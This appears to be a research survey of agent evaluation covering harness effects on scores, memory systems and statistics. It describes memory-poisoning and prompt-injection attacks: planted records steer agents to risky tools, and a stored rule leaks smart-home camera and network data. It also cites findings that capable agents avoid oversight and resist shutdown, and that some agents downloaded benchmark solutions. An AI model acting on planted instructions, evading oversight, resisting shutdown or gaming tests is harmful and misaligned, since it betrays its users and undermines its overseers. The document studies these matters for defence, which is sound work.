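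Some unsafe behavior doesn't involve an attacker, and greater capability may make it worse. Li and colleagues cite AgentMisalignment, a benchmark that tests whether agents avoid oversight, resist shutdown or seek power. On average, more capable agents did these things more often.

A more capable model can also have a higher ASR even if it follows planted instructions less often, because it is more likely to complete the attacker's task when it does follow them. Suppose an old model follows 20% of planted instructions and completes the attacker's task in 35% of those cases, for an ASR of 7%. If its replacement follows 10% but completes the task in 90% of those cases, the ASR rises to 9%.

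## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

When two labs test two models in different harnesses, part of the gap between the scores may come from the harnesses. Researchers can measure that part only by running the same models in more than one harness.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 309 single-turn tasks from BFCL V4 in two forms. In the usual form, the model writes each call as JSON, the structured text format most harnesses expect. In the other, it writes a short Python program that calls the tools, and the harness runs the program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of OpenAI's models.

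| Model | Calls as JSON | Calls as code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, leads Sol by about 10 points with JSON and trails it by about 28 with code. If one lab had tested GPT-4o with JSON and another had tested Sol with code, the two models would have seemed equally good. If the first lab had used code and the second JSON, Sol would have led by 17 points.

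*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into four parts. Written as a formula, the score of model *m* in harness *h* is

S(m, h) = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the model's average advantage, and β_h is the harness's average advantage. The interaction γ_mh is how much better or worse this model does in this harness than those averages predict, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. If the labs use different harnesses, the gap between their scores is

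S(A, 1) − S(B, 2) = (α_A − α_B) + (β_1 − β_2) + (γ_A1 − γ_B2) + noise

We cannot work out the separate terms on the right from one observed number. Using the same harness for both models removes the β terms but leaves the interaction, which can be large. For example, switching from JSON to code raised Sol's score by 10.6 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 26.9.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini often wrote a backslash and the letter n where their programs needed a line break, so Python rejected the programs. Much of GPT-4o's loss with code came from this error rather than from poor tool choice. The other 11 models scored 4.3 points higher on average with code than with JSON. The code version also presented the tools differently and used a longer prompt, so the format of the calls may not explain the whole difference.

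Patel and colleagues also tested a third arrangement, in which the model had to find the tools in files, but they used only 31 tasks per condition. When they added unrelated tools to bring the total to 128, accuracy fell by 32 points on average with files and by 2 points with JSON. A researcher who used only the file version could easily blame the long tool list for a drop that came mostly from how the harness delivered the tools.

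BFCL V4 includes a test of format sensitivity, which EvalScope lists alongside web search and memory as a building block for agents. BFCL reports the result separately and doesn't count it toward the overall score, so a model that handles only one format well can still rank high.

### Where the software affects the result

Zhu and colleagues describe several layers at which the software around a model can change its score. The first is the provider's filter. A prompt that works through OpenAI's service can fail through Microsoft's Azure, which offers the same models but enforces its own content policy. The benchmark records a failed task whether the filter blocked the request or the model made a mistake.

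GPT, Claude and Gemini models support native tool calling, which returns tool calls in a dedicated part of the provider's response. A harness that supports only native calling would miss any calls a model writes as plain text, even if the text named the right tool.

Strict parsing can lower a score substantially. GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote Python programs with faulty line breaks, scored 24 points lower with code than with JSON. A harness that repaired the line breaks before running the programs would probably have recovered many of the calls.

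Providers also have different rules for tool schemas. OpenAI accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a tool's name, so a tool called `server.restart` must be renamed. Google's Gemini rejects schemas that contain `additionalProperties`, a keyword that controls whether a call may include undeclared parameters. A researcher who tests both companies' models has to write separate schemas or simplify one for both. Even these small changes may affect the comparison, since wording can change which tool a model picks.

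BFCL's prompt is about 200 words long and mainly specifies the format of the answer. The prompt in smolagents, an open-source agent framework, exceeds 2,000 words and includes four worked examples and instructions for making and revising a plan. BFCL's prompt tells the model to point out when no function fits, whereas the smolagents prompt tells it to always make a tool call and supplies a `final_answer` tool for when it needs no other. A scorer that counted `final_answer` as an ordinary call would mark every correct abstention as wrong.

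The way a harness reports errors can affect a score. smolagents labels a failed call as an error and prompts the model to try again, while BFCL returns the error as ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues expect some models to recover under smolagents but get stuck under BFCL, although they don't report testing this. Harnesses also differ in how they store and shorten earlier steps.

Live web content adds variation that no harness controls. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same BFCL questions, once with saved web pages and once with live search. One question asked for the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The agent correctly answered Zhang Yiming with the saved pages, but answered Zhong Shanshan with live search, where the top result contained an outdated sentence. For another question, a school's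 website blocked every request, so the agent could not confirm the headmaster's name and ran out of steps.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replace a model without notice and keep its name. Two runs with identical settings may therefore test different models.

### How much a new harness changes the score

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was an early large attempt to compare models, harnesses and benchmarks together. It covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Before that, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. The project had to discard all results from one τ-bench harness because log analysis revealed a data leak.

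The leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 harnesses, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). But many combinations of model and harness are missing, and only nine models appear on every benchmark. A harness that mostly ran with strong models would have a high average for that reason alone. Because many models and harnesses appear in more than one combination, statistical methods can partly correct for this.

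Several more systematic studies found that the model mattered much more than the harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, the average scores of nine models spanned 27.2 points, while the average effects of the harnesses ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points. Changing the harness changed a single model's score by at most 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) combined results from many benchmarks and estimated that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses.

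Such ratios depend on which models and harnesses the researchers include. Adding one very weak model widens the range between models without changing the harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compared models much closer in strength. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points within each harness. In six of nine comparisons, the model that scored higher in one harness scored lower in the other. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance, because the gaps between models were just a few tasks.

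Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeated runs with the same setup to measure how much of the difference between harnesses was due to chance. They tested seven models in three coding harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. On a larger set of 447 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, averaged over four models.

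That result is striking for tool design because mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The list of tools could still matter for other work, since a command line is enough for most coding tasks but can't replace access to a company's refund system.

Some models' scores did vary considerably between harnesses. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Many of its answers reached the length limit, and OpenCode did not let the model continue them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Testing only one of these models would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode affects the other.

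Some large gaps between published scores may come from how well researchers connected a harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Internet access can also affect scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents based on DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked web access.

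Weaker models may depend more on their harness, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, the scores of weaker models varied more between harnesses (correlation −0.73), but there was little sign of this in the share of tasks that earned full credit (+0.16).

A harness can also change which tools a model uses even if the final score barely changes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how agents reproduce the results of research papers. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified programs and 3% from looking at a figure. In the CORE-Agent harness, the shares were 21% and 31%. A benchmark that compared the agent's calls with a fixed sequence would therefore score the same model differently in the two harnesses.

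### Information and model size

Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's configuration: the information it received, whether it reasoned before acting, how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer, its time limit, and the size of its backbone model. They tested all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 18,240.

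The tasks were scientific coding problems, such as estimating how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red. For each one, the agent could use a specialist model, which it had to find and operate by writing code. On three of the tasks, the specialist was better than the backbone model alone, and the main measure was the share of that gap the agent closed:

G = (S − B) / (R − B)

*S* is the agent's score, *B* is the backbone's score without tools, and *R* is the specialist's score when used properly. An agent that gains nothing from the specialist scores 0, and one that matches it scores 1.

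To compare the five factors, Wiedmann and colleagues averaged G for each setting of a factor and took the difference between the highest and lowest averages. They then divided that difference by the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same configuration. The table shows the results for information and model size.

| Factor | DNA classification | Galaxy images | RNA structure |
|---|---|---|---|
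| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks. But its settings ranged from no guidance to a complete recipe for the task, while the models all came from one family and ranged from 35 billion to 397 billion parameters. The factors could have ranked differently with less detailed recipes or a wider range of models.

The effect of more time also depended on the model. Small, medium and large models all finished more runs when they had more time. The largest model's results improved, but the small and medium models' results got worse on average, perhaps because they spent the extra time on approaches that weren't working. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than information. A company that improved its agent's instructions based on the first experiment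 might therefore have gained more from a longer time limit.

These experiments bear on tool selection only by analogy, since choosing a function from a list is much simpler than operating a scientific model. The fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, is closer to tool selection. The backbone could answer the questions with 97% accuracy on its own, and the specialist with only 67%, yet the agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged about 69%. Using the unnecessary tool lowered their accuracy by nearly 30 points, and changing the configuration did little to prevent this.

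### Software faults that look like safety

Faults in the harness can also make an agent seem safer than it is. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested whether an agent would store a planted instruction to forward emails and follow it in a later session. The test counted an attack as successful if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address.

In an early version of the test, the tool for drafting emails returned the message "Task complete". A model could take this to mean it had finished and stop before calling the separate tool for sending emails. The attack then failed, although the model had not resisted it. Leong replaced the message with an instruction to call the sending tool next. The new wording does not mention the attacker, but it may encourage a model to send an email when the user asked only for a draft. The attack success rate can be too low with the first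 message or too high with the second, so researchers need to publish the text their tools return.

A tool can affect what a model does even when the model isn't using it. As a defense, Leong removed the tool for recalling stored facts from six models. Five of them then saved the planted instruction much less often during the first session, although they had not been using the recall tool there. Their attack success rate was zero, but in most runs the agent had no stored instruction to recall, so the test could not show whether blocking recall would have stopped the attack.

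A programming error had an even larger effect. Leong's harness mixed up the arguments when an agent saved or recalled a fact, so the planted instruction was lost. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in none of ten runs with the error and in all ten after Leong corrected it.

Provider rules also created false signs of safety. Claude Opus 5 never saved the planted instruction, but a content filter ended each session as soon as the agent retrieved a document, so Leong classed the model as impossible to evaluate rather than resistant. In other tests, Amazon's service for running models rejected calls with invalid tool names. This ended 17 runs early, and Leong excluded them.

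An attack success rate of zero is more convincing if attacks succeed against another model in the same harness. But a fault can affect one model and not another, as the filter did, so researchers also need to read the logs of the runs in which nothing happened.

### Should every model run in the same harness?

Zhu and colleagues argue that comparisons between models need a standard harness. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

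1. An agent's abilities show only over a series of decisions, so testing them requires a harness and an environment.
2. The harness and environment affect the score independently of the model.
3. A difference in scores can be attributed to one cause only if everything else stays the same.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants to compare models has to run them in the same harness and environment.

The standard would set how the harness builds prompts, stores earlier steps and reads tool calls, while each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting from smolagents and want the standard to have numbered versions, so that nobody compares scores from different versions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has already run several benchmarks in a shared harness based on smolagents, which suggests the plan is feasible.

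The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is generally true, but Liu and Han's results suggest that the effect is often small between mature harnesses. The third holds for a controlled experiment, but a result from one harness may still not apply in another.

One objection is that companies train models for particular harnesses. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude with its own tool schemas, and Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Zhu and colleagues want a neutral harness because they accept that a company's own harness favors its own models. But even a harness that no model developer owns can suit some models better than others. On the 309 BFCL tasks, GPT-4o would beat GPT-5.6 Sol if the standard harness required JSON calls, but Sol would win easily if it required code.

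Another objection is that people use finished products, so they need to know how well each model works in the harness it comes with. Zhu and colleagues reply that choosing a product and comparing models are separate tasks that need different tests.

The reply answers the objection about products, but not the one about training. Which model contributes more can depend on which harness is held fixed. Zhu and colleagues compare their proposal to a wind tunnel, where engineers test different wings in the same flow of air, but such tests would be much less useful if the best wing in one tunnel were often the worst in another.

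A better standard would therefore include several harnesses that differ in important ways, such as one that uses JSON calls and one that uses code. If a model leads in all of them, its makers have good reason to credit the model. If the order of the models changes between harnesses, the scores for each harness should be published separately, because a single ranking would hide the change. Running several harnesses multiplies the cost of long agent tasks, but it adds little to the cost of single-call tests of tool selection.

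## What difference does the memory system make?

Memory systems differ in what they store, whether a language model rewrites the records first, and how much they return for a new task. These differences can affect how well an agent works and how easily an attacker can mislead it.

### What the systems store and return

The simplest kind of memory is a set of plain text files. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory, includes two examples, the built-in ("native") memories of the agent harnesses OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw keeps notes in files and searches them for excerpts that match the task. Hermes keeps two short blocks of text, of up to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and copies them into the prompt at the start of every session. An agent in Hermes therefore reads nearly everything in its memory, relevant or not.

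Other systems run as separate software. In Mem0's usual design, a language model extracts facts from a conversation and compares them with the stored ones, then adds, updates or deletes records. A search later returns the records closest in meaning to the new task. Mem0-Graph also indexes the names and topics in each record and ranks a record higher if it shares them with the query. A-MEM stores notes, and a language model gives each one keywords, tags, a description of the context and links to related notes.

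*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes two more memory systems. MemoryBank summarizes what it stores and gradually discards it, following a model of human forgetting. MemoryOS arranges its memory in layers.

The table shows the versions that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Memory system | What it stores | Changes by a separate model call | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
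| OpenClaw native | Text files | None | Up to six matching excerpts |
| Hermes native | Two short blocks of text | None | Both blocks, at the start of a session |
| Mem0 | The submitted text | None in these tests | Five records by default |
| Mem0-Graph | The submitted text, with linked names and topics | None in these tests | Five records |
| A-MEM | Notes | Adds keywords, tags, context and links | Five notes |

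Results reported for the same memory system can reflect different ways of handling records. Chen and colleagues turned off Mem0's fact extraction, so it stored the submitted text unchanged. In *MemMorph*, Zhang and colleagues used Mem0 with a Llama-3-8B model that processed records before storage.

### One record in two systems

Suppose an operator tells the agent, "Terminate web-07 only if the diagnosis shows disk damage. In March the disk was just full, and deleting old logs fixed it."

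With fact extraction on, Mem0 would probably split this into two records, one about termination and one about the fault in March. The first might keep the condition or become "Terminate web-07 when it has disk problems". When web-07 next reports a disk error, the search could return the termination record without the March record. The agent would then have a reason to call `terminate_instance` and no reminder that a full disk can look similar.

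The version of A-MEM tested by Chen and colleagues would keep the operator's text in a single note. A language model would add keywords such as "web-07" and "disk", and compare the note with its five closest neighbors to create links. A search that matched the note would return the condition and the March fault together. The agent would have more text to read, but would be less likely to miss the condition.

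Memory systems can lose the conditions attached to a fact. Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, and used the same model to answer questions from the stored records. In one example, a character named Thorne built clockwork automatons only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved records mentioned the automatons and a chart of his motivation but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start building at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not" and suggested he might do some related work, although the correct answer was a clear no.

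An LLM judge classified each error by whether the fact was missing from the store, distorted, or intact but not retrieved. All four systems lost important details when a condition was spread over several sentences. Storing every conversation word for word prevented these losses but made scattered facts harder to retrieve. No system was best at everything, and using a stronger model inside the memory system generally did not help.

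### Three kinds of memory in BFCL

BFCL V4 tests three kinds of memory store with the same kind of questions. A *key-value store* files each record under a label, a *vector store* finds records by similarity of meaning, and a *recursive summary* is a single text that the model keeps revising. According to EvalScope, the software fills the memory before the test begins. *AgenticQwen* (2026) explains that the model then gets a stored snapshot instead of the earlier conversation.

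*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) reports scores for a model trained to work with long documents and for its base model. *TriAxialKV* (2026) gives scores for another open model, averaged over three runs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Key-value | Vector | Recursive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenLong-L1.5 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, its base model | 11.0 | 16.1 | 41.9 |
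| Falcon3-10B | 10.5 | 16.2 | 48.4 |

The type of memory store mattered much more than the long-document training. Switching from key-value memory to a recursive summary raised the base model's score by 31 percentage points, while the training raised its key-value score by 6 points. The training made almost no difference with the other two stores. The percentages for the two Qwen models are consistent with 155 questions per store, so the training changed the result by one question with vector memory and three with the summary.

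A recursive summary may do better because the model does not have to find the right record, though it must read a longer text accurately. Falcon's results give some support for this explanation. *TriAxialKV* also tested methods that save computer memory by storing a model's internal representation of its input less precisely. Two of these methods lowered Falcon's summary score to 37.8% and 35.3%, while its other two scores rose slightly. A third method did not lower the summary score.

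All three models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may search a store much better. The advantage of a summary may also disappear with thousands of records, because the summary has to omit more of them. But *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) also reports a low key-value score for Qwen3-32B, 16.1%, so low scores are not specific to these three models.

These tasks ask whether an agent can recall information, and not whether the information leads it to a better tool.

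### Remembering what each tool does well

*ToolMem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory improves an agent's choice of tool. The tools were AI models that write text or generate images, so several could attempt each task, but with different quality. The agent, based on GPT-4o mini, built notes on each tool's strengths and weaknesses from about 200 scored examples per benchmark. A note might record, for example, that an image generator renders short text well.

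For each new task, the agent retrieved relevant notes and predicted every tool's score on a five-point scale. Xiao and colleagues then took pairs of tools that had received different scores and counted how often the agent's predictions ranked the better one higher. For comparison, they gave the agent the most similar past examples without turning them into notes.

| Type of tool | No memory | Past examples | ToolMem notes |
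|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6% | 9% | 27% |
| Images | 9% | 27% | 33% |

The notes and past examples came from the same data, so the form in which the agent stored its experience mattered, especially for text.

All these figures look very low compared with the 50% that picking a tool at random would achieve, because predicting the same score for both tools counts as a mistake. Without memory, the agent probably predicted a tie in most cases, so part of the gain may come from predicting fewer ties rather than from knowing better which tool was stronger.

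Accuracy improved most, from 7% to 62%, when the agent chose between two Qwen models with 110 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. But the agent identified essentially none of the cases in which the small model had done better, so always choosing the large model would have been at least as accurate. A fair test of this kind of memory needs both that rule and an agent without memory as baselines.

### The same planted records in three systems

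A memory that improves tool choice also gives an attacker a way to influence that choice. In the main experiments of *MemMorph*, three planted records steered agents with Mem0 towards a risky tool. Zhang and colleagues also tested the same records with MemoryBank and MemoryOS. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Benchmark | Mem0 | MemoryBank | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|---|
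| MetaTool | 78.6 | 69.3 | 67.1 |
| τ²-bench | 68.2 | 56.8 | 59.5 |
| ToolBench | 79.6 | 71.4 | 68.8 |

The Mem0 column is identical to the Llama-3-8B results in the comparison of ten models, so the table probably comes from that model. The differences between memory systems could be larger or smaller with a different model.

The attack succeeded less often against MemoryBank and MemoryOS than against Mem0, by 8 to 12 percentage points, but this does not show that those two systems are safer. Zhang and colleagues developed the records mainly for Mem0, although they checked one part of the format on all three systems. An attacker who targeted MemoryOS from the start might do as well as this attack did against Mem0.

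The comparison also lacks attack hit rates (AHRs) for MemoryBank and MemoryOS, so it is unclear whether these systems returned the planted records less often or whether what they returned influenced the model less.

Another test separates the two effects for Mem0. Zhang and colleagues planted the records either by writing them directly to the store or by conversing with the agent, which sent them through all of Mem0's processing. On MetaTool with Llama-3-8B, the conversational route lowered AHR from 93.8% to 82.9% and ASR from 78.6% to 71.4%. Assuming the agent chose the risky tool only after seeing a planted record, it chose that tool in about 84% of the cases where it saw one with direct planting, and 86% with conversation. The processing made the agent less likely to find the records, but no less likely to choose the risky tool once it read them.

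The comparison of the three systems also used direct planting, and it is unclear whether directly planted records went through the memory system's rewriting step. The paper's general description says every record does, but its account of the conversational test presents this step as an extra obstacle, which suggests that directly planted records skipped it. If they did, the table mainly compares how the three systems search their stores, not how they rewrite records.

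A memory system can also check records before storing them. When GPT-4o mini inspected each new record and rejected suspicious ones, ASR fell from 78.6% to 54.9%. The check also rejected 4.3% of ordinary records, which an agent might have needed.

### A growing store

The number of stored records also affects how often attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues planted three records once and let the store grow from 300 ordinary records to 2,000. With 300 records, the new attack had succeeded in more than 50% of tasks for every model and set of tools in the main experiments. With 2,000, its success rate was 43.1%, compared with 28.8% for the strongest of the older attacks.

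When memory holds more ordinary records, the planted ones compete with more of them for the few places in the search results. The ordinary records also describe successful runs, so the agent may read more good examples alongside any planted record. ASR alone does not measure how much each effect contributed.

The planted records' share of the store fell by a factor of nearly seven, from 1% to 0.15%, but ASR fell by less than half. Even so, a researcher who tested one memory system with 300 records and another with 2,000 could mistake the effect of store size for a difference between the systems' designs.

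### From storage to damage

Zhang and colleagues measured a single tool choice, while MemSecBench tracks malicious content from when an agent stores it, through its consequences, to its removal. The benchmark has 310 cases from office work, daily life, and coding and science. Chen and colleagues ran each case with every combination of two harnesses, four memory systems and three models, for a total of 7,440 runs.

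In one case, the malicious content is a rule that allows a smart-home agent to share device faults, camera information and network details with an after-sales group without asking again. In a later session, the homeowner requests an ordinary maintenance summary. The attack succeeds if the agent retrieves the rule, follows it and sends the information to a simulated outside service. The service's records must confirm the transfer, so an agent that only says it will send the information does not count.

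Each case has three stages. In the first, the agent meets the malicious content during a task and may store it. If it does, Chen and colleagues make two copies of the memory. They use one for the later task and the other to test whether the agent can clean up its memory. Four rates describe the results:

- The *poisoning rate* is the share of all cases in which the malicious content ends up in memory.
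- The *exploitation rate* is the share of poisoned cases in which the agent later retrieves the content, acts on it and causes the harm.
- The *end-to-end ASR* is the share of all cases that go through both steps.
- The *selective repair rate* is the share of poisoned cases in which the agent removes or corrects the malicious content and keeps every legitimate memory that the test requires.

The end-to-end ASR is the product of the first two rates. With OpenClaw, its native memory and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent stored the content in 298 of 310 cases and caused the harm in 183 of those 298:

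298/310 × 183/298 = 183/310 = 59.0%

On average across all 24 combinations, the malicious content reached the memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent retrieved it in 76.1%, acted on it in 53.7% and caused the specified harm in 50.3%. The largest drop was between retrieving the content and acting on it.

The 84.2% poisoning rate is high partly because of the benchmark's design. In a published example, the user's own request tells the agent to save the malicious exception to long-term memory. The benchmark assumes that an attacker can get content this far, so the rate is not an estimate of how often attackers would manage this in practice.

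### The same switch with opposite effects

The table shows the end-to-end ASR for all 24 combinations, in percent.

| Harness and model | Native | Mem0 | Mem0-Graph | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.5 |
| OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | 41.3 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 39.4 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 57.1 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 53.5 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.5 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.8 |
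| Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | 34.8 | 48.7 | 45.8 | 41.0 |
| Hermes, GPT-5.5 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 46.8 |

With MiniMax-M3, switching from native memory to Mem0 lowered the ASR from 41.3% to 33.9% in OpenClaw but raised it from 34.8% to 48.7% in Hermes. Testing only one harness would therefore have been misleading about Mem0's effect in the other.

The increase in Hermes occurred because the agent stored malicious content more often with Mem0. The poisoning rate rose from 59% to 87%, while the exploitation rate fell slightly, from 59% to 56%. Hermes's small native memory may have kept some malicious content out, but its size cannot fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek stored the content in that same memory in 92% of cases.

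The two native memories also differ, with one searchable and the other copied into the prompt, so switching to Mem0 was a different change in each harness. This does not fully explain the reversal either, because MiniMax's ASR was still 15 points higher in Hermes when both harnesses used Mem0.

The exploitation rates have a more consistent pattern. They were lower with Mem0, Mem0-Graph and A-MEM than with native memory in all 18 comparisons that kept the harness and model the same. For GPT-5.5 in Hermes, for example, the rate was 73% with native memory and 54% with A-MEM. Once malicious content was in memory, agents were less likely to cause the harm if they used one of the separate systems. Some of this difference could be a selection effect, because each rate covers only the cases in which that setup stored the content.

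Averaged over all harnesses and models, the four memory systems have similar ASRs, from 48.8% for Mem0-Graph and A-MEM to 52.8% for native memory. Averaging hides most of the memory system's effect, because large changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Removing the planted record

Chen and colleagues test repair by asking the agent to check its memory for security problems, without naming the malicious content. Deleting everything would remove the threat but fail the test. In the server example, the agent would have to delete a false instruction to terminate web-07 and keep the true note about the full disk.

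Agents were much better at removing malicious content than at keeping legitimate memories. On average, they removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept all the required legitimate memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. The table shows this selective repair rate, in percent, for each combination.

| Harness and model | Native | Mem0 | Mem0-Graph | A-MEM |
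|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.3 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 87.6 |
| OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 55.7 | 89.4 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 48.9 |
| Hermes, GPT-5.5 | 51.2 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

A-MEM had the highest repair rate with every model in the OpenClaw harness, but the lowest with two of the three models in the Hermes harness. With GPT-5.5, its rate was 93.3% in OpenClaw and 24.0% in Hermes. Each harness connects to A-MEM through its own adapter, which Chen and colleagues count as part of the system under test. The adapters or the harnesses' instructions could explain the difference, but the experiment did not vary them separately.

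A low ASR did not always come with a high repair rate. In Hermes, A-MEM gave GPT-5.5 both the lowest ASR and the lowest repair rate of the four memory systems. An operator who expects some attacks to succeed would have to weigh ASR against repair rate.

Even a successful repair in MemSecBench does not prove that the danger is gone, because the benchmark checks the final contents of the memory but does not rerun the later task to see whether the agent now behaves safely. One successful run is enough to show that an attack works, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovery requires checking everywhere the same influence could become active again.

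### How reliable are the MemSecBench results?

The benchmark relies on an LLM judge for everything except checking that the agent wrote something to memory. The judge agreed with one human annotator on 453 of 500 verdicts (90.6%) and with another on 459 (91.8%). An end-to-end success depends on four of these verdicts. If each were correct 91% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be correct in about 69% of cases. The effect on the ASR is smaller than this suggests, because one wrong verdict often does not change the overall result.

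The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the three models under test. It might interpret its own runs differently from those of MiniMax-M3 or GPT-5.5, and the overall agreement rate would not show this. Comparisons between memory systems on the same model are less affected, but the judge could still interpret a long A-MEM note less reliably than a short line in a file.

Each combination ran every case only once. The reversal with MiniMax involves changes of 23 and 43 cases, but native memory and A-MEM differ by only six cases for the same model in OpenClaw. Repeating the runs would show how much of each difference is ordinary variation.

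### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

To isolate the effect of a memory system, researchers need to keep the model, harness and tasks the same, as *MemSecBench* does. They also need to give each system the same past experience and the same number of ordinary records, since the *MemMorph* attack became much less successful as the memory store grew.

The memory systems should return similar amounts of text. Setting each one to return five records is not enough, because five A-MEM notes can be much longer than five short facts from Mem0. Longer results give the agent more useful context, but they also leave more room for planted content.

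Memory systems can differ in search quality for reasons unrelated to their design. In MemSecBench, Mem0 and A-MEM used different embedding models to find matching records. A-MEM also used the agent's own backbone model to annotate new notes, so replacing the backbone changed the memory as well. Using the same embedding model throughout, and one fixed model for any annotation or rewriting, would remove both complications.

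Some differences should remain, however. Hermes's native memory is small by design, and enlarging it to match Mem0 would create a system that nobody uses. As with harnesses, someone choosing a finished product needs a test that runs each system with its normal settings.

Attack tests need to give the attacker an equal chance to adapt to each memory system, because reusing records developed for Mem0 gives every other system an advantage. As in other attack tests, researchers also need to run the agent with a clean memory and measure how well it does ordinary work. A memory system that never returned a record would have an ASR of zero in MemSecBench but be useless to the agent looking after web-07.

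## How many tasks and runs does a comparison need?

An agent's score depends partly on chance. The tasks are a sample, and another equally good set might have been easier or harder. The agent may also handle the same task differently from one run to the next, and if an LLM judge grades the runs, its verdicts can vary too. How many tasks and runs a comparison needs depends on how much scores vary for these reasons and how small a difference researchers want to detect.

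### How precise is a single rate?

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate the agent would have over an unlimited number of similar tasks. If the agent attempts *n* independent tasks once each and succeeds at a rate *p*, then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% *confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate. If many researchers repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. MemMorph's highest success rate against Mem0 on MetaTool tasks with Llama-3-8B was 78.6%. If this figure comes from 600 independent tasks, the interval is ±3.3 percentage points.

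However, those tasks came from only three scenarios. Tasks in the same scenario share tools and a setting, so their results are probably correlated. If each scenario has *m* tasks and the correlation between any two of their results is *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With 200 tasks per scenario, a correlation of just 0.05 would widen the interval from ±3.3 to about ±11 points. Three scenarios are too few to measure the correlation well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

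The simple formula also fails for rates near zero. If an attack fails in all 50 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the attack could never work. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. When there are no successes, it runs from zero to

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 50 trials, the upper limit is 3.84 / 53.84, or about 7%. An agent that resisted all 50 attacks might still give in to one in 14. To bring the upper limit below 1%, a researcher would need about 380 independent trials with no successful attacks.

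Rare successes cause the same problem in tests of ability. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long tasks in business software. Claude Opus 4.7 completed four tasks (3.8%) and GPT-5.5 completed two (1.9%). The first rate is twice the second, but their Wilson intervals overlap, at 1.5% to 9.3% and 0.5% to 6.6%.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

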